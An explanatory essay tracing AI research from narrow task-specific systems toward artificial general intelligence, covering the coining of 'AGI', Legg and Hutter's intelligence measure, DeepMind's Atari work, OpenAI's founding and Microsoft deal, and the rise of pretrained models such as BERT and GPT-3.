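# How AI research moved from narrow systems toward artificial general intelligence, 2000s to 2020s

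## What is narrow AI, and how did "AGI" become the name of the older goal?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do what people do by thinking. Around the year 2000, most AI researchers wrote programs for single tasks, and few worked openly on machines with general intelligence. Two decades later, the best-funded laboratories named general intelligence as their goal, and one model could do work that had once needed many specialised ones. That goal dates back to the founding of the field in the 1950s, and its name was the first thing to change, in the early 2000s.

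Narrow AI means a system that does one task or works in one domain, such as chess or medical diagnosis. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can learn and perform about as wide a range of intellectual tasks as a human, though definitions differ, sometimes a lot. Machine learning is the family of methods in which a program gets its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. A neural network is one kind of machine-learning program, made of simple connected units loosely modelled on nerve cells. Training adjusts the strength of each connection. Learning from data does not by itself make a system general. A neural network that can only find tumours in X-rays has learned nearly everything it does, but it is as narrow as Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 mostly by brute-force search.

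### The founders' aim and the turn to specialised programs

The researchers who named the field wanted to build general intelligence. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) outlined a two-month, ten-man study at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956, based on the conjecture that a machine could in principle simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence". Their topics included language, abstraction, creativity and machines that improve themselves, and they expected to make a significant advance on at least one such problem in one summer. They acknowledged that the computers of the day might be too slow and too small, but thought the bigger obstacle was that nobody could yet write programs that made full use of them.

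The General Problem Solver, a famous early program, took a goal such as finishing a puzzle and split it into subgoals until each was small enough for a simple rule of thumb. It could solve the Towers of Hanoi and sums in which letters stand for digits. It did not learn, and Pennachin and Goertzel judged in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* that the problems it solved were not really general.

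Programs of that era also tended to break on cases their programmers had not foreseen. *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* (2018) describes how researchers responded. Some narrowed the domain until they could write down all the knowledge a program would need, which produced expert systems. After an impasse in the 1980s, research moved away from ill-defined problems and toward algorithms for tasks with an exact mathematical statement. These algorithms are general in the sense that they work on any problem of the right mathematical form, but a person has to put the problem into that form first.

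Expert systems were more flexible than this history may suggest, though only within one domain. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, compared them with an ordinary payroll program, which has tax rules buried in its code, so a programmer would have to recode it before it could use the same rules to give tax advice. An expert system stores its knowledge explicitly and has some flexibility in how it applies that knowledge.

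Nilsson (1995), a senior figure in AI, wrote in *Eye on the Prize* that the field had first aimed at people's general problem-solving ability, then shifted to "performance programs", each highly competent in a limited area. He claimed that the field was beginning to shift back toward general, humanlike competence, and that the new general programs would use the specialised ones as tools, much as people do.

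Wang (2006), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found that mainstream AI research still focused on domain-specific problems. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University in Philadelphia, attributed this focus to hype and failed predictions, and reported that many of his colleagues saw it as a sign that the field had matured. He thought it was a mistake. He rejected the hope that general methods would emerge once AI had covered enough special cases, because a solution to one problem usually mixes the general principle with tricks that work only there, and separating the two afterwards is very hard, perhaps impossible. He also argued that once researchers fix a set of test problems, someone can build a program that does well on those and can do nothing else, so he wanted to judge a system by how much, and how fast, it could learn. He proposed a system that starts out like a child, with no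 particular domain built in, and becomes a specialist through experience.

Wang was developing a system of this kind, called NARS, so he was not a neutral observer, but he granted that the mainstream produced sound and valuable research. He and Nilsson agree that the turn happened. In a talk the next year (*Artificial General Intelligence*, 2007), Wang dated it to the 1970s and 1980s and said that calls for general-purpose systems had been returning since 2004, both inside and outside the mainstream.

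### Where the name came from

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" had appeared once before anyone in the field adopted it. In 1997 Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about war. Gubrud worried mainly about molecular machines that build copies of themselves. Two rival states with such machines could multiply their arsenals within hours or days, and the one that started late might never catch up. The paper discussed artificial intelligence because it could replace people, who otherwise limit war production. People get tired, make mistakes, and resist being herded into senseless wars.

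Gubrud defined AGI as systems that at least match the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can do almost any industrial or military job that would otherwise require a human mind. His examples range from managing a mine to planning a battle. The systems need not copy the brain or be conscious.

The name that stuck came from a search for a book title. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that around 2002 he was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on approaches to powerful, broadly capable AI. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel knew was too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but he liked the other options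 less.

One alternative was "strong AI", which the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used to mean roughly the same thing. Goertzel objected that the term implied other systems were weak, which seemed needlessly rude to people whose systems worked. He pointed out that Deep Blue, for example, is a strong chess player. He also objected that the philosopher John Searle had already used "strong AI" in a different sense, concerning whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "General" usefully recalled the *g* factor, the general ability that psychologists believe IQ tests measure. But Goertzel admitted that the word was imperfect, because no real intelligence is totally general.

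*Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) instead credits Goertzel, Legg and Peter Voss, another contributor to the book, with coining the term together in 2002. This account and Goertzel's agree on the year, the book and Legg's part in it. Where they differ, Goertzel's is perhaps more believable, because he disclaims an invention he could easily have claimed. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

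Goertzel's dates are less reliable. He dates the publication of *Artificial General Intelligence* to 2005, but Springer released the hardcover on 30 November 2006 with a copyright date of 2007, which is why references give either 2006 or 2007. His preface to a later collection, *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence*, also gives 2006 and adds that the contributors had written most of the material in 2002 and 2003.

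Wang thought "AGI" described nothing new, since "AI" had originally meant the same thing and the two meanings had only later diverged. The new term was useful mainly because people doing different work now used the old one.

### The argument of the 2006 book

Pennachin and Goertzel opened with the contrast between narrow AI and AGI, which has framed the discussion ever since. Narrow AI shows intelligence in one specialised area. AGI, as they described it, solves a variety of complex problems in a variety of domains and controls itself, "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions". Their AGI sounds like a person, which is much more than Gubrud required. His definition would include an unconscious system that could replace a factory manager.

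The two editors wrote that much narrow research presupposes that solving small, well-defined problems in isolation brings general intelligence closer. They accepted that up to a point, but argued that the best way to build a single faculty by itself is often very different from the best way to build it inside a complete mind, so the finished parts may not fit together. AI already had programs that were good at chess and others that could verify theorems in particular kinds of logic, but none that was good at logical and mathematical reasoning in general. In building Novamente, their own system, which combined ideas from several schools of AI, the editors found that plugging separate modules together did not work, and the team had to more or less reinvent most of the ideas it borrowed.

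This evidence is rather thin, since it consists of one team's experience and an appeal to cognitive theory, from editors with their own system to promote. The history they told could also support the other side, because direct attempts at the whole problem had gone badly too. Cyc, a project begun in the mid-1980s to write all of common sense into formal logic, had produced a useful database but drifted from its original aim. Japan's Fifth Generation project, another attempt to put all the pieces together, had failed. Pennachin and Goertzel blamed that failure on the lack of an underlying theory of mind, and complained that the rest of the field had wrongly concluded that integration was a bad idea. They may be right, but the failure is consistent with both explanations.

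The book presented a variety of approaches, none of them proven. Wang contributed NARS, which reasons with a logic of uncertainty he had devised. Hugo de Garis wanted to evolve thousands of small neural circuits and assemble them into an artificial brain. Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber began with the mathematics of an ideal agent, which would need impossible amounts of computation, and looked for versions that a real machine could run. Voss combined several neural-network learning methods. The book covered neural networks as a whole fairly briefly, and its editors remarked that these had not inspired quite as many direct attempts at general intelligence as logic-based methods had.

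Pennachin and Goertzel favored integration and thought Novamente had an excellent chance of achieving AGI. But they called researchers' hunches about their own projects "highly chancy" and noted that, because the chapters contradicted one another, a good percentage of the contributors had to be significantly wrong. They added that AGI might even arrive "by methods totally unrelated to those described here".

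### A very small field

Work on AGI had, in the editors' words, "a bit of a bad reputation", as if its practitioners were trying to build a perpetual motion machine. They seem to have been far from the mainstream of AI research. Goertzel (2007) estimated that at least 50 of the 2,000 people at a mainstream AI conference, or 2.5 per cent, were now interested in talking about human-level general intelligence. He presented this as progress, saying that such conferences had held no workshops or special sessions on the subject five years earlier.

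The first gathering under the new name was a workshop in Washington, DC, on 20 and 21 May 2006, according to *AGI 2006* in the computer-science bibliography dblp. Goertzel called it probably the first large collision between academic AI researchers and radical futurists. The researchers included Stan Franklin of the University of Memphis and Sam Adams of IBM, and the futurists included de Garis and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI. Goertzel found the gap between the two groups surprisingly small. He thought many of the academics cared more about general and even superhuman intelligence than they liked to admit at work. He predicted that a single moderate breakthrough would set off a renaissance of such research within 5 to 15 years.

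A regular conference followed. The first met at the University of Memphis on 1–3 March 2008, according to the listing in VLDB's *AGI 2008*, and accepted 49 papers. Sources disagree about the second, partly because Goertzel's account of the naming places it in 2010 and partly because the 2006 workshop is easy to mistake for one of the series. The full title of the proceedings, *Artificial general intelligence*, confirms that the second conference met in Arlington, Virginia, on 6–9 March 2009. That date fits the annual series described in *Report on the Sixth Conference on Artificial General Intelligence* (Kühnberger, Rudolph and Wang, 2013), which began in 2008 and reached its sixth meeting in 2013.

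The organisers of the Arlington meeting capped attendance at 150 in the preliminary announcement, AGI-09's *Second Conference on Artificial General Intelligence*. In *Roadmap for Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2009) counted about 100 people, most from academic institutions. Sponsorship tiers ran from $1,000 to $10,000, according to AGI-09's *Call For Papers*. Although the meeting was small, the conferences had the cooperation of AAAI, the main American association of AI researchers, from the start.

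### Legg and Hutter's measure

A field devoted to general intelligence needed some way of saying what it was. Legg and Hutter had already collected about 70 definitions of intelligence for the workshop volume. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, boiled the common ones down to "an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then turned that phrase into a formula:

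$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ (upsilon) is the universal intelligence of the agent $\pi$. An agent is anything that chooses its next action from the history of what it has seen, done and earned so far.
- $\mu$ is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle. After each action it sends back an observation and a reward, and the pattern of rewards defines the goal.
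- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a score between 0 and 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it.

The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight on each environment, and it halves with every extra bit of complexity. The weights have to be unequal because the set of environments is infinite. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, people answer 10. A certain fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would be marked wrong on an intelligence test. Legg and Hutter reasoned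 that if preferring the simple pattern is part of being intelligent, a measure of intelligence should favour agents that do so.

Deep Blue gets a low overall score. It does very well at chess, but chess gets little weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe, and Deep Blue scores low everywhere else. Legg and Hutter ranked it below an almost trivial learner that keeps a table of which actions have worked well, picks the best one nine times out of ten, and otherwise acts at random.

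A toy version with three environments, of complexity 1, 2 and 3, shows the arithmetic. Suppose one specialist scores 1 in the second environment and 0 in the others, a generalist scores 0.4 in all three, and another specialist scores 1 in the first and 0 in the others. Each entry below is the environment's weight times the agent's score.

| Environment | Weight | Specialist at K = 2 | Generalist | Specialist at K = 1 |
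|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| K = 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 |
| K = 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **0.25** | **0.35** | **0.50** |

The generalist beats the specialist in the K = 2 environment, as the idea of general intelligence would suggest, but loses to the specialist in the K = 1 environment. To beat that specialist, it would have to score more than 0.57 in all three environments. The formula gives no extra credit for breadth itself. Deep Blue ranks low because its one skill lies in a complicated environment, and a program with one very simple skill could rank much higher.

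The ranking also depends on the programming language used to measure the length of programs. Legg and Hutter noted that changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits to any environment's complexity, and few bits if both languages are reasonable. For very simple environments, though, a single bit is enough to matter. If another language swapped the complexities of the first two environments, the two specialists would swap totals, and the generalist would beat the specialist that had previously beaten it. Critics later objected that definitions of intelligence carry hidden values, and the choice of language may be one source of them.

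A more basic obstacle is that nobody can compute $K$. Being sure that a program is the shortest one for the job requires knowing what every shorter program does, and some of those run forever, with no general way to tell which. $K$ can be approximated, but Legg and Hutter were clear that they were offering a definition and not a practical test. They compared it to the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which is exact even though no finite set of checks can prove that a given sequence meets it. They could not say how a human would score. They wrote that so much of the brain is specialised for handling the human senses that some machine-learning algorithms might not score far below humans.

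## How did DeepMind and OpenAI make AGI a company mission?

By 2010, the people who wanted to build AGI had a name for it, an uncomputable definition and a small annual conference, but hardly any money. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London that year. Hassabis was a former game designer with a doctorate in neuroscience, and Legg had helped devise both the name and the definition. In DeepMind's *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation* (2019), Hassabis recalled that they were working in "a very unfashionable area".

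That August, Hassabis, then 34, gave a talk at a conference beside San Francisco Bay. According to JPT's *DeepMind and Google*, he started to say he would discuss approaches to building something, paused, and then said "AGI". The account may exaggerate the pause, but few founders seeking investment were using the term in public. Hassabis later told a newspaper that he expected AGI to master cancer, climate change, genomics and macroeconomics, among other subjects.

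DeepMind's early investors included Peter Thiel and Elon Musk, who both later helped fund OpenAI. Google bought the company in January 2014, reportedly for at least $400 million. DeepMind had little to sell then, so Google was presumably paying for the researchers and their methods. Google later used their work to save energy in its data centres, improve Android batteries and recommend apps. The sale also gave DeepMind an owner that could afford to fund its research. In an email included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, put DeepMind's 2016 operating expenses at about $250 million before computing costs, compared with roughly $20 billion in net income for Google's parent company.

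### One design for seven games

A month before the sale, DeepMind demonstrated its approach in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013). The paper describes neural networks trained to play seven games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. They learned through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards and gradually learns to favour the actions that bring more reward in the long run. Here, the reward was the change in the game's score. Nobody tells the program which move was right, and a reward may arrive thousands of steps after the move that earned it.

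The network's input was the last four frames of the game, in grey and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. Its output was one number for each joystick action, between 4 and 18 of them depending on the game. Each number estimated the future reward from taking that action and playing well afterwards. Usually the program took the action with the highest number, and sometimes it moved at random so that it would come across better moves. Training pushed the estimate for the chosen action toward this target:

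$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

- $r$ is the reward the program has just received.
- $s'$ is what the screen shows next, and $Q(s', a')$ is the network's own estimate for each action $a'$ it could take there.
- $\gamma$ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

In Breakout, for example, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Suppose moving left earns nothing now but leads to a screen where the network's estimate for the best action is 1. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the target for moving left is 0.9. If the network had estimated 0.5, training raises that estimate a little. After many repetitions, the estimates for earlier moves also reflect the value of the brick hits they made possible.

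Earlier attempts to combine this kind of learning with neural networks had often been unstable because the estimates could diverge. The DeepMind team had the program store its most recent million frames and learn from random samples of them, rather than only from what it was doing at that moment. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that switching this memory off made performance much worse in later work on the same design.

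The table gives the average scores. The last column uses Google Research's scale from the later work, where random play is 0 per cent and the human player is 100 per cent.

| Game | Random play | Network | Human expert | Network, human scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
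| Q*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |

The networks beat the human expert at three of the seven games. Mnih and colleagues described Beam Rider as close to human performance, although the figure was only 53 per cent, and attributed the three worst results to those games' need for long-term strategy. The last column averages 143 per cent, but Breakout alone accounts for more than half of the total. Legg and Hutter's formula has a similar weakness, since one very high score can make up for failure elsewhere.

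Even so, this was a step toward generality. Deep Blue's programmers had built it for chess, whereas the DeepMind team used the same network design, learning method and settings for every game, and gave the program no information about any of them. The only exception was Space Invaders. The program processed every fourth frame of the other games, but in Space Invaders this made the lasers invisible because of the rate at which they blink, so the team used every third frame.

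The team used the same method for every game but trained a separate network for each one. A network that had mastered Breakout could not play Pong, so each network was about as narrow as Deep Blue. DeepMind's 2015 paper in *Nature* extended the work to 49 games, again with a separate network for each, and reached at least 75 per cent on the human scale in 29 of them. A few games stayed difficult for years. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) dates success across a set of 57 games to 2020, with a system that used an extra controller to manage its learning in the different games.

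DeepMind's board-game programs became more general in much the same way. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had learned partly from records of human games. AlphaZero, announced the next year, was given only the rules and learned by playing against itself. The same algorithm mastered Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), though each game again required a separately trained network. By 2019 a successor, MuZero, could learn all three games and Atari games without being given the rules.

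### What OpenAI said in private and in public

OpenAI began partly as a response to DeepMind. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that he would prefer "someone other than Google" to develop it first. On 24 June he proposed the mission "to create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment", and Musk replied, "Agree on all".

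The public announcement that December was more modest and did not mention being the first to build AGI. OpenAI (2015) introduced a non-profit company that would "advance digital intelligence" for the benefit of humanity, and described existing systems as "impressive but narrow". It called the more distant prospect "human-level AI" and said nobody could easily predict when it might come within reach. When it did, OpenAI argued, the world would need a leading research institution that put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests.

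OpenAI's founders do not seem to have been hiding their goal. The company's announcement suggested that AI might eventually match humans on "virtually every intellectual task", which amounts to AGI. While drafting it, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's first chief technology officer, told Musk that he would be comfortable with a stronger message, and that the wording mainly had to appeal to researchers. Musk wanted the announcement to appeal more to the general public and to give a larger funding figure. He thought $100 million would sound "hopeless" next to what Google or Facebook was spending, and the announcement said that the funders had committed $1 billion.

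OpenAI later named AGI in its mission. A saved mission page says the company's mission "is to build safe AGI". The page is undated but probably comes from the second half of 2017, because it gives a full-time staff of 60 and an internal memo from that July counted 55. The Charter, which OpenAI published in April 2018, defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The draft that Altman had sent Musk about a week earlier said "creative work", a narrower test. Like Gubrud's 1997 definition, the Charter's is about the jobs a machine can do, and it doesn't require the worries and feelings in Pennachin and Goertzel's. Critics have since attacked this focus on work.

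The Charter also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it. The founders probably would not have extended this offer to DeepMind. On OpenAI's launch day in 2015, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers", and OpenAI raised each founding researcher's salary by $100,000 the next day. Two months later, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its philosophy was "one mind to rule the world". In September 2017, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, told Musk that they shared his fear that Hassabis could create "an AGI dictatorship". They added that Musk could also become a dictator if he got the control he was demanding over OpenAI.

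People on opposite sides of a lawsuit selected the emails in *OpenAI Email Archives*, so the collection may leave out calmer discussions. But the emails from 2015 and 2016 are good evidence of motive, because they were written before the lawsuit. Musk later gave a simpler explanation, testifying that OpenAI exists because Larry Page of Google called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Musk was suing OpenAI when he testified, though his account also traces the company's origin to a quarrel with Google.

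### Why the mission needed investors

In February 2016 Sutskever thought that AI was limited mainly by a lack of ideas. He told Musk that large clusters of computers helped but mattered less than top people. By July 2017 he wrote that "if our computers are too slow, no amount of cleverness will result in AGI". He explained that a big cluster had previously let a laboratory run more experiments but not larger ones, so a university could keep up with Google. Researchers had since learned to spread a single experiment over hundreds of chips. OpenAI had 600 graphics processors, the chips commonly used to train neural networks, and he wanted 5,000. He estimated that Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, had about 100,000.

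In his memo, Sutskever estimated that the hardware needed for AGI would cost less than $10 billion in total. He also predicted that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years, but it was not. OpenAI's systems were still narrow. Its best-known project was a program that played the video game Dota 2 one-on-one, and at the time of the memo people could still beat it by "playing weirdly". Another project was a robot hand learning to turn a Rubik's cube.

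The founders were already discussing a for-profit company. Musk wanted to start with a majority of the shares and control of the company, and the talks collapsed that September. He left the board in February 2018, and in December told the others that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". Donors were unlikely to give that much. Brockman had reported in January that the people he approached had some interest in donating but a "very large appetite" for investing.

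In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company. Its first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in. Anything above the cap would go to the original non-profit, which kept control. In *The OpenAI Mission*, a post published with the announcement, Brockman and Sutskever argued that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, had made steady progress in many domains since 2012 with a small set of simple tools. They thought this made it "reasonable to start taking AGI seriously", though they could not say how far away AGI was.

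Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that July. OpenAI (2019) now described AGI as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one human. No person could meet that standard, so in some ways it is higher than the Charter's. OpenAI also acknowledged in the announcement that building an AI system still took "a lot of manual engineering for each well-defined task". Thirteen years after Pennachin and Goertzel complained of AGI's bad reputation, Microsoft (2019) pledged in its own press release to "deliver on the promise of artificial general intelligence".

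OpenAI said selling a product would change its focus, so it planned to license its "pre-AGI technologies" instead, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that the licences were meant to pay for building AGI, and that OpenAI would refuse any that went against its mission.

### The AGI clause

Microsoft's licence covered OpenAI's "pre-AGI" technology, and its commercial rights to that technology would end once OpenAI achieved AGI (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). For years OpenAI alone could decide when that had happened, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would declare AGI too early (Fortune, 2025). The worry was reasonable, because a declaration could free OpenAI from its obligations, and the Charter's definition leaves plenty of room to argue about what counts as "most" work or as "highly autonomous".

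The companies reportedly settled on a more concrete test in 2023. Willison quotes a report in The Information that they would count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Lawyers could work with that figure, but it is a poor measure of intelligence, because a narrow product could make enough money to pass and competition could keep a very general machine's profits too low.

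In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their terms again, and OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would now last until 2032 and include models built after AGI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

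This arrangement lasted six months. In February 2026 the companies said their contractual definition of AGI had not changed. Then on 27 April OpenAI (2026) announced new terms that relied on calendar dates and did not mention AGI. Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Decoder also reported that the clause was gone.

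### Other companies, and the move to "superintelligence"

Meanwhile, the goal of building AGI spread to companies that had once dismissed it or left it to others. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, called Musk's fears about AI "hysterical" and said machines would always be subservient and not "superhuman", unless people really messed something up. In January 2024 he announced that the company, by then called Meta, aimed to build general intelligence. The next year he moved its AI work into a division named Meta Superintelligence Labs. Musk started his own for-profit laboratory, xAI, in 2023, and Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 to co-found Safe Superintelligence.

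Superintelligence usually means an intellect far beyond the best humans in almost every field, so it is nominally a more ambitious goal than AGI. The idea was already familiar at these companies, since Musk and Altman had both read Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* around the time they founded OpenAI. The word probably became more attractive as AI systems grew more capable and AGI began to sound close, or ordinary. It also had a practical advantage for Microsoft, whose contract with OpenAI had attached legal consequences to "AGI".

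Microsoft has moved furthest from its 2019 position, when it paid OpenAI to build AGI. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) describes how the revised deal left Microsoft free to compete directly with OpenAI. By June 2026, Microsoft was out to prove that it could achieve superintelligence on its own, according to *Microsoft's AI Chief Insists He's Not Posting Thirst Traps on Main* (Dellinger, 2026). Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, had co-founded DeepMind in 2010.

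## How did one general model come to replace many task-specific ones?

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, engineers still built most working AI systems for a single task. They usually trained a neural network on labelled examples of one task, producing a task-specific model that could do only that task. Image recognition had made this approach famous.

The main contest was the ImageNet challenge, in which programs had to identify what a photograph showed. Its training data held 1.3 million labelled images in 1,000 categories, according to *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014). A program could make five guesses per photograph, and its error rate was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won with a deep neural network, which had an error rate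 of 16.4 per cent according to the organisers' account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). The runner-up's was 26.2 per cent, according to *Deep Image* (2015), and by 2014 the best entry had reached 6.7 per cent, close to the human error rate of 5.1 per cent.

Experts had previously written code by hand to turn raw pixels into useful features. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, describe how deep networks learned the features themselves, so that one design could serve many applications. But as with DeepMind's Atari programs, each application still needed its own trained network. Researchers reused ImageNet networks as a starting point for other image tasks, but the cost of labeling training data limited this approach.

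### Pretraining, fine-tuning and prompting

A model can learn from text without people labeling it, because a program can hide a word, have the model guess it and check the guess against the original. Guessing well across billions of sentences takes some grasp of grammar, facts and tone, which is useful for other tasks too. Pretraining means training a model on a very large, broad body of data, often with this kind of guessing, before anyone uses it for a particular task. It became much more powerful after 2017, when Google researchers introduced the Transformer, a network design that processes the words of a passage in parallel and so makes good use of modern chips.

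Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google (2018) pretrained BERT, a Transformer, on 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia by having it guess 15 per cent of the words or word fragments in each passage. They then fine-tuned it, which means they trained it further on examples of a particular task. BERT set records on eleven language tasks with only one small extra layer for each. But every task still needed labelled examples and its own fine-tuned copy of the model.

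Few-shot prompting removes the need for a separately trained copy of a model for each task. The user puts a few examples of the task in the model's input, without changing its weights (the strengths of its connections). This suits models that predict the next word of a text, because they can treat the examples as the start of a document and continue the pattern.

Researchers have tried all three methods on the same sentiment classification benchmark, SST-2, where the task is to decide whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative.

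Kim (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, trained a task-specific network whose filters scanned three, four or five words at a time. Its accuracy was 82.7 per cent when it learned only from labelled reviews, and as much as 88.1 per cent when it started from word vectors, which was already a modest form of pretraining. These vectors were lists of numbers, one list for each word, that another program had learned from 100 billion words of news. Training on reviews changed the closest word to "bad" from "good" to "terrible". The original vectors presumably placed "good" closest because the two words fit into the same sentences.

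Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned the larger version of BERT on 67,000 labelled examples in at most an hour on one of Google's AI chips.

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, prompted GPT-3, which OpenAI had released the year before. Their sample prompt labels "Subpar acting" negative and "Beautiful film" positive, then leaves the label for "Amazing" blank. The model's answer is the label to which it assigns the higher probability as the next word. GPT-3's average accuracy was 71.6 per cent with no examples, 93.6 with four and 95.6 with eight.

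| Method | Labelled examples | Training for this task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific network (Kim) | Tens of thousands | A whole network from scratch | 82.7% |
| Fine-tuned BERT (Devlin and colleagues) | 67,000 | Up to an hour | 94.9% |
| Prompted GPT-3 (Zhao and colleagues) | 8 | None | 95.6% |

The scores come from separate studies, so the gap between the last two means little. The large difference is in what the user has to supply. Prompting isn't cheap overall, because someone has to pay for the pretraining, and GPT-3 is about 500 times the size of BERT.

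Prompting with examples was also fragile. When Zhao and colleagues used a smaller version of GPT-3 to classify reviews as positive or negative, reordering the same four examples in the prompt raised accuracy from 54 per cent, near chance, to 93 per cent. The model tended to repeat labels that were common in the prompt or close to its end. When the review was replaced with "N/A", GPT-3 still gave a 62 per cent probability that it was positive. Measuring this bias and correcting for it raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points on some tasks.

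### GPT-3

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) wanted to do without the labelled datasets. They pointed out that a person can usually do a new language task after a short instruction or a couple of examples, whereas fine-tuning a model takes thousands. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-2 could pick up tasks from its input, though weakly, and they suspected that larger models would do this better.

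OpenAI kept GPT-2's design almost unchanged for GPT-3 but made the model more than 100 times larger. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training) in 96 layers. It trained on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. About 60 per cent of them came from a filtered archive of the web, and the rest from books, Wikipedia and pages that Reddit users had linked to. Its input could hold 2,048 tokens, usually enough for 10 to 100 examples of a task.

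The table compares GPT-3's few-shot scores with the best earlier results.

| Test | Task | GPT-3 | Best earlier result | Was the earlier model fine-tuned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Supply the last word of a passage | 86.4 | 68.0 | No |
| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions | 71.2 | 68.0 | Yes |
| SuperGLUE | Eight language tasks, averaged | 71.8 | 89.0 | Yes |
| WiC (part of SuperGLUE) | Say whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | 49.4 | 76.1 | Yes |
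| ARC Challenge | Answer school science questions | 51.5 | 78.5 | Yes |
| DROP | Read a passage and reason about its numbers | 36.5 | 89.1 | Yes |

TriviaQA is better evidence for general models than LAMBADA, where GPT-3's win looks largest. The earlier record holder on TriviaQA was fine-tuned for the task and could search 21 million documents, while GPT-3 had to answer without looking anything up. On LAMBADA, GPT-3 beat another language model. There was no fine-tuned specialist to beat because the test has no labelled training set. The examples in the prompt helped GPT-3 on LAMBADA by showing that the answer had to be exactly one word.

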